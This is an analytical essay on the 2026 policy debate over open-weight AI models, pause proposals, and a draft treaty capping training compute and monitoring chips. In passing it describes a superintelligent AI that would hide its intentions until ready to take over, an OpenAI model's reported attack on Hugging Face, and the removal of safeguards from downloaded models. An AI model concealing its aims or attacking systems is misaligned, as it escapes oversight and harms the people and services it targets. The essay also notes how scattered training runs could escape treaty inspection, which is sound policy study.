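In its 2025 submission, a16z describes itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". It gains from open weights even when a Chinese laboratory publishes them, because the start-ups it funds can build on a free model and avoid the cost of training one. The Yicai report *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) adds that restrictions would leave venture investors with fewer ways to sell their holdings at a profit. Both a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed the July letter, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group whose founding the two firms led in 2025.

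The firm replies that closed laboratories have interests too. Two days after the letter, Ben Horowitz discussed the danger of a handful of laboratories dominating AI on a16z's show. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the three most prominent companies that had not signed the letter would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations near a trillion dollars, according to 吕, and those valuations depend on customers paying high prices for closed models. The argument became somewhat weaker when OpenAI and Google signed.

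Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, a newsletter essay in favour of the letter, calls signing it "a selfish act" that also serves customers. It explains this with an old idea from business strategy, that companies want whatever people buy alongside their own product to be cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from cheap models, while the companies that sell the models do not.

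### Do open weights slow the frontier?

That conflict over prices is also the basis of an argument that open weights slow AI down. The firm has always said the opposite, and in the 2025 submission it credits the "extraordinary recent progress in AI" in significant part to open publication and open release. But in July 2026, during the debate over Kimi K3, Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist". Laboratories pay for larger training runs with money from profits or from investors hoping for profits. When a free model does nearly as well as a paid one, customers leave or demand a lower price, and less money remains for the next run.

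Ball's employer has a stake in this argument, but a16z's own paper supports the argument's first step. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research finding that switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and saved consumers $25 billion that year. Much of that saving would have come out of the closed laboratories' revenue.

The second step, from lower revenue to less training, is less certain. Suppose that a laboratory's current model earns $400 million a month after running costs, and that a better one would earn $1 billion. With no open rival, the better model adds $600 million a month, so over a year it would be worth spending up to

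12 × $600 million = $7.2 billion

to train it. Now suppose that a free model matches the current one, which stops earning anything, and that another will match the better one six months after its launch. The better model then adds its full $1 billion a month, but only for half a year:

6 × $1 billion = $6 billion.

The most the laboratory would spend has fallen, as Ball predicts. But if open developers took eight months to catch up, that limit would rise to $8 billion, because a company whose old product has become worthless has more to gain from a new one. The laboratory would also have less cash of its own and would need more patient investors. Whether open weights slow training therefore depends a good deal on how long open developers take to catch up with closed ones.

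Accelerationists split over Ball's claim. Verdon partly agreed and proposed tariffs on Chinese models, an odd remedy from someone who wants governments to leave AI alone and citizens to have more of it. Tariffs would also be hard to apply, since they are normally a share of the price and the models are free to download. They would have to fall on companies that charge for access to the models. Bayeslord distinguished two meanings of "acceleration", the scaling of the largest models and the spread of AI through the economy. Open weights might slow the first while speeding up the second. A supporter of a pause, who cares mostly about the first, could welcome that result, but someone more worried about criminals with capable models could not.

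Others denied Ball's premise, and some evidence supports them. Companies can pay for training models without selling access to them. 吕 reports that in March 2026 Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models, money it can recover by selling chips. Open releases also spread techniques. According to Huxiu, many American frontier models borrow from Chinese open ones or build on them, so each dollar spent on training may buy more progress even if laboratories spend less. Too little time has passed since July to show which effect is larger, because laboratories commit to chips and data centres years in advance. I think the evidence suggests that openness modestly reduces spending and modestly improves efficiency, with no good reason yet to think that either effect dominates.

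### A law that would force laboratories to publish

If Ball is right, a government could slow the frontier by requiring openness. The software engineer Jake Gold proposed this in *An open letter to Dario* on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for the industry to pace its development and accept outside evaluators. Gold (2026) asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it launched. Gold prefers this law to compute thresholds and evaluators because, like Andreessen, he expects those rules to protect the leading laboratories, which would help write them.

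Gold writes that his law has "nothing in it to game or dodge", but it exempts internal and research models. A laboratory could keep its best system for its own research, or sell access privately to a few large customers, and release only weaker models to everyone else. Frontier training could then continue with fewer outsiders able to see it. If only the United States passed the law, Chinese laboratories would also get every publicly available American model free on the day of its release.

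The proposal would also remove the main safeguard of closed release, which is that a company can withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous a month after launch. Copies of the model would remain in circulation even if the law were repealed.

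## How pause advocates answered

Supporters of a pause disagree about open weights. Some consider them irrelevant, because a pause concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Others expect published models to make any pause less effective over time, and would also restrict chips or releases. Few campaign against open weights as such. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its activism.

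### Stopping the next model

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) argues that a pause does not require a ban on open weights. The author, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, asks only that governments stop frontier development. The danger in this account is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, until one is too powerful for anyone to contain. Open models are not yet capable enough to start that process, and the laboratories that develop them have far less computing power than the necessary experiments and training runs require.

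The evidence for this worry comes from a closed laboratory, Anthropic, which METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, studied for 11 weeks in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still concludes that full self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and that "we could stop the labs".

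An accelerationist could answer with GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced in August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it reused the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. In October, *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's researchers also got it to turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

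A laboratory can improve a model a good deal without training a new one. Post-training on that scale still takes a laboratory's chips and staff, and GLM-5.3 remains behind the best closed models, so danielms's main point still holds. But a pause that limited only new base models would not have covered GLM-5.3.

### How far behind open models are

A pause that binds only the leading closed laboratories keeps the frontier from advancing until another developer catches up. Estimates of how long open developers need range from about three to ten months.

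On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag. It measured the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to do so. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. That difference suggests that open developers train, perhaps by accident, on material close to the public tests. The figure for private tests may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosts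 whose bugs can lower the scores. Even so, the lag is probably longer still on real work, according to the paper.

It is less clear whether the gap is widening. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. On cyber tasks, however, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's estimate for cyber tasks was six to seven months. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 set a new record for open models in a joint British and American test of attack skills but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

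danielms thinks the gap is "probably" widening and links to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR measured Anthropic's pace, and a faster leader pulls away only if its followers do not speed up as well. The general gap has probably grown a little since early 2025. Nobody has shown a change large enough to alter the argument about a pause.

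Suppose the best open models are six months behind the best closed ones, and the closed laboratories stop today while open developers carry on at their usual pace. In about six months the best open model would match the best closed one, and open developers would then advance the frontier themselves. Catching up might take somewhat longer, since the closed laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Open developers might also advance more slowly once they had nobody to copy.

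Supporters of a pause accept this arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It estimates that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years.

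On this view, Horowitz is right that a pause in one country would fail quickly, but the cause would be Chinese laboratories continuing to train. The pause would fail just as quickly if those laboratories kept their weights private.

An agreement could also bind the makers of open models. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so an agreement with Beijing would cover them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. In Webster's view, the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. This falls short of agreeing to a halt, but it suggests that China is not unconditionally committed to openness.

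### Inspecting chips

Andreessen's charge was that stopping AI means watching every computer. By November 2023, five months after his essay, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft goes into much more detail. Its main limits are these:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations.
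- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces this, and each would have a veto. Its members would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

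For most people this is a convincing answer to Andreessen. Hardly any private person owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so the inspectors would have no business with laptops or gaming computers. A small cluster is also of little use for a forbidden run. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them perform

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second,

and would need about five years to reach 10^24.

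The limit on further training is much easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach the limit of 10^23 operations in about six months, so someone with a downloaded model and a legal, unmonitored cluster could exceed it without giving inspectors a reason to visit. Published weights do weaken the treaty here, because a violator starts from a finished model and needs only a tenth of the computation that the draft allows for a new one.

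A developer could also scatter a run over many small sites. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 operations,

six times the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval and about a seventeenth of the level at which it bans a run. Scher and colleagues count machines as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, and they limit memory as well as speed to make scattered training harder. That settles whether such a run is legal. Inspectors would still have to find it.

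### When less computing power is enough

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. As an illustration, suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations today. After two years at that rate it takes

10^27 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

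The compute requirement would fall below the Sanders-Casar bill's 10^25 threshold after a little over four years, and below MIRI's 10^24 threshold after a little over six. If AI systems doubled the speed of this research, the requirement would fall ninefold a year and both periods would halve.

The computation needed fell faster than that between two models in Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates, in a figure it labels speculative, that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released the following January, took about 5.8 × 10^24 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. A limit of 10^25 operations would have blocked GPT-5 but allowed a model nearly as capable less than six months later. Some of the reduction may come from learning from stronger models, which helps a laboratory reach the frontier more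 than it helps it advance the frontier.

Accelerationists are right that a threshold fixed in 2026 would not contain AI for good. Supporters of a pause can answer that four years is much longer than the six months the 2023 letter asked for, and that regulators can lower a threshold. But regulators would then have to inspect ever smaller clusters. If computing needs fell threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to drop to less than one after three years to give the same assurance. Inspectors would then be looking for single machines, and Andreessen's warning would start to come true.

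Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem, writing that without limits on research, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They also worry about sudden advances such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. They therefore want to ban research that leads towards more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Permitted training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods from an approved list.

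So the draft treaty spares ordinary computer owners by restricting what researchers may study. Horowitz's complaint that regulating models means regulating math is exaggerated for limits on data centres, but it is a fairly accurate description of the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

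How persuasive this argument is depends on whether one expects superintelligence. Andreessen doesn't expect an AI that could escape its owners, so he would see many of the treaty's drawbacks and few of its benefits. Verdon can less easily dismiss the argument, because a monopoly on powerful AI is the outcome he fears most. But he could fairly object that the treaty would put two governments in charge of nearly every large cluster in the world.

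### Restricting releases or chip production

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, thinks open weights are a serious problem in their own right. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written after the July letter, he argues that nothing can make an open frontier model safe, because users can remove its safeguards once they have downloaded it. He expected open models to match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, within about a year.

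He also thinks, contrary to Andreessen's argument about freedom, that keeping the most dangerous weights private would leave everyone freer. He argues that governments will not tolerate private individuals who can do as much damage as a hostile state. If the models are already everywhere, a government that wants to prevent the damage has to watch what people do with their computers. To keep the benefits of open weights for safety research, he favours giving researchers access to a model's inner workings without publishing the weights.

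The signatories of the July letter would answer that well-equipped defenders make such surveillance unnecessary, and Mowshowitz himself says that enough software flaws could be patched in time. Restricting releases would also do little unless the rule applied to Chinese laboratories too.

Some supporters of a pause would stop the production of new AI chips for data centres. They reason that if people can remove the safeguards from open models, even perfect safety work at a closed laboratory protects the public only until an open model catches up. They also doubt that inspectors can verify what people do with chips. A factory for advanced chips, by contrast, costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, so nobody can hide one.

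A halt to production would be the easiest of these measures to verify and probably the most disruptive, since scientists, weather forecasters and hospitals use the same chips. It would also leave existing chips running. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding chips already in use, because the number of unmonitored chips matters to them, whatever their share of the total. Their draft lets factories keep making chips but requires that the new chips be tracked.

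Export controls are a milder tool that governments already have. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a pause, those would be chips and the machines that make them. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei takes a similar position. Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open weights, and Amodei says that keeping Chinese models out of the United States would not address the risks that worry the company most. He wants export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Accelerationists can object that export controls slow a rival without requiring anyone to stop, so they could prolong an American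 lead as easily as they support a pause.

### Leaving open weights alone for now

Alexander doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but he would not put political effort into banning them today. He writes that people hate to prepare for a disaster and overreact once one has begun. He therefore thinks campaigners should push for early action only where the first warning would come too late.

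A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, because a capable system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking with open models does not, because it would cause perhaps billions of dollars in damage and governments would then step in. Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening, but expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and one small attack would be enough to bring on a ban. He concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack before AI makes a far deadlier one possible.

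Mowshowitz argues that people may not react until something catastrophic happens, and cites the muted response to an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A ban that follows a disaster also cannot recall copies of open models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could automate much of AI research, governments have to control use as well as training. If the weights of such a model were public, controlling its use would require the surveillance that the treaty tries to avoid, so waiting is safe only while open models remain well short of that level.

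Alexander would still support good policies that happen to hurt open weights, provided their supporters openly admit the damage. MIRI's treaty would hurt open weights a lot. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24, so both exceed the treaty's limit several times over. People could keep running the copies they have, but no laboratory could train another model on that scale and publish it. An open-source developer therefore has good reason to oppose the treaty, even though it is not aimed at open weights.
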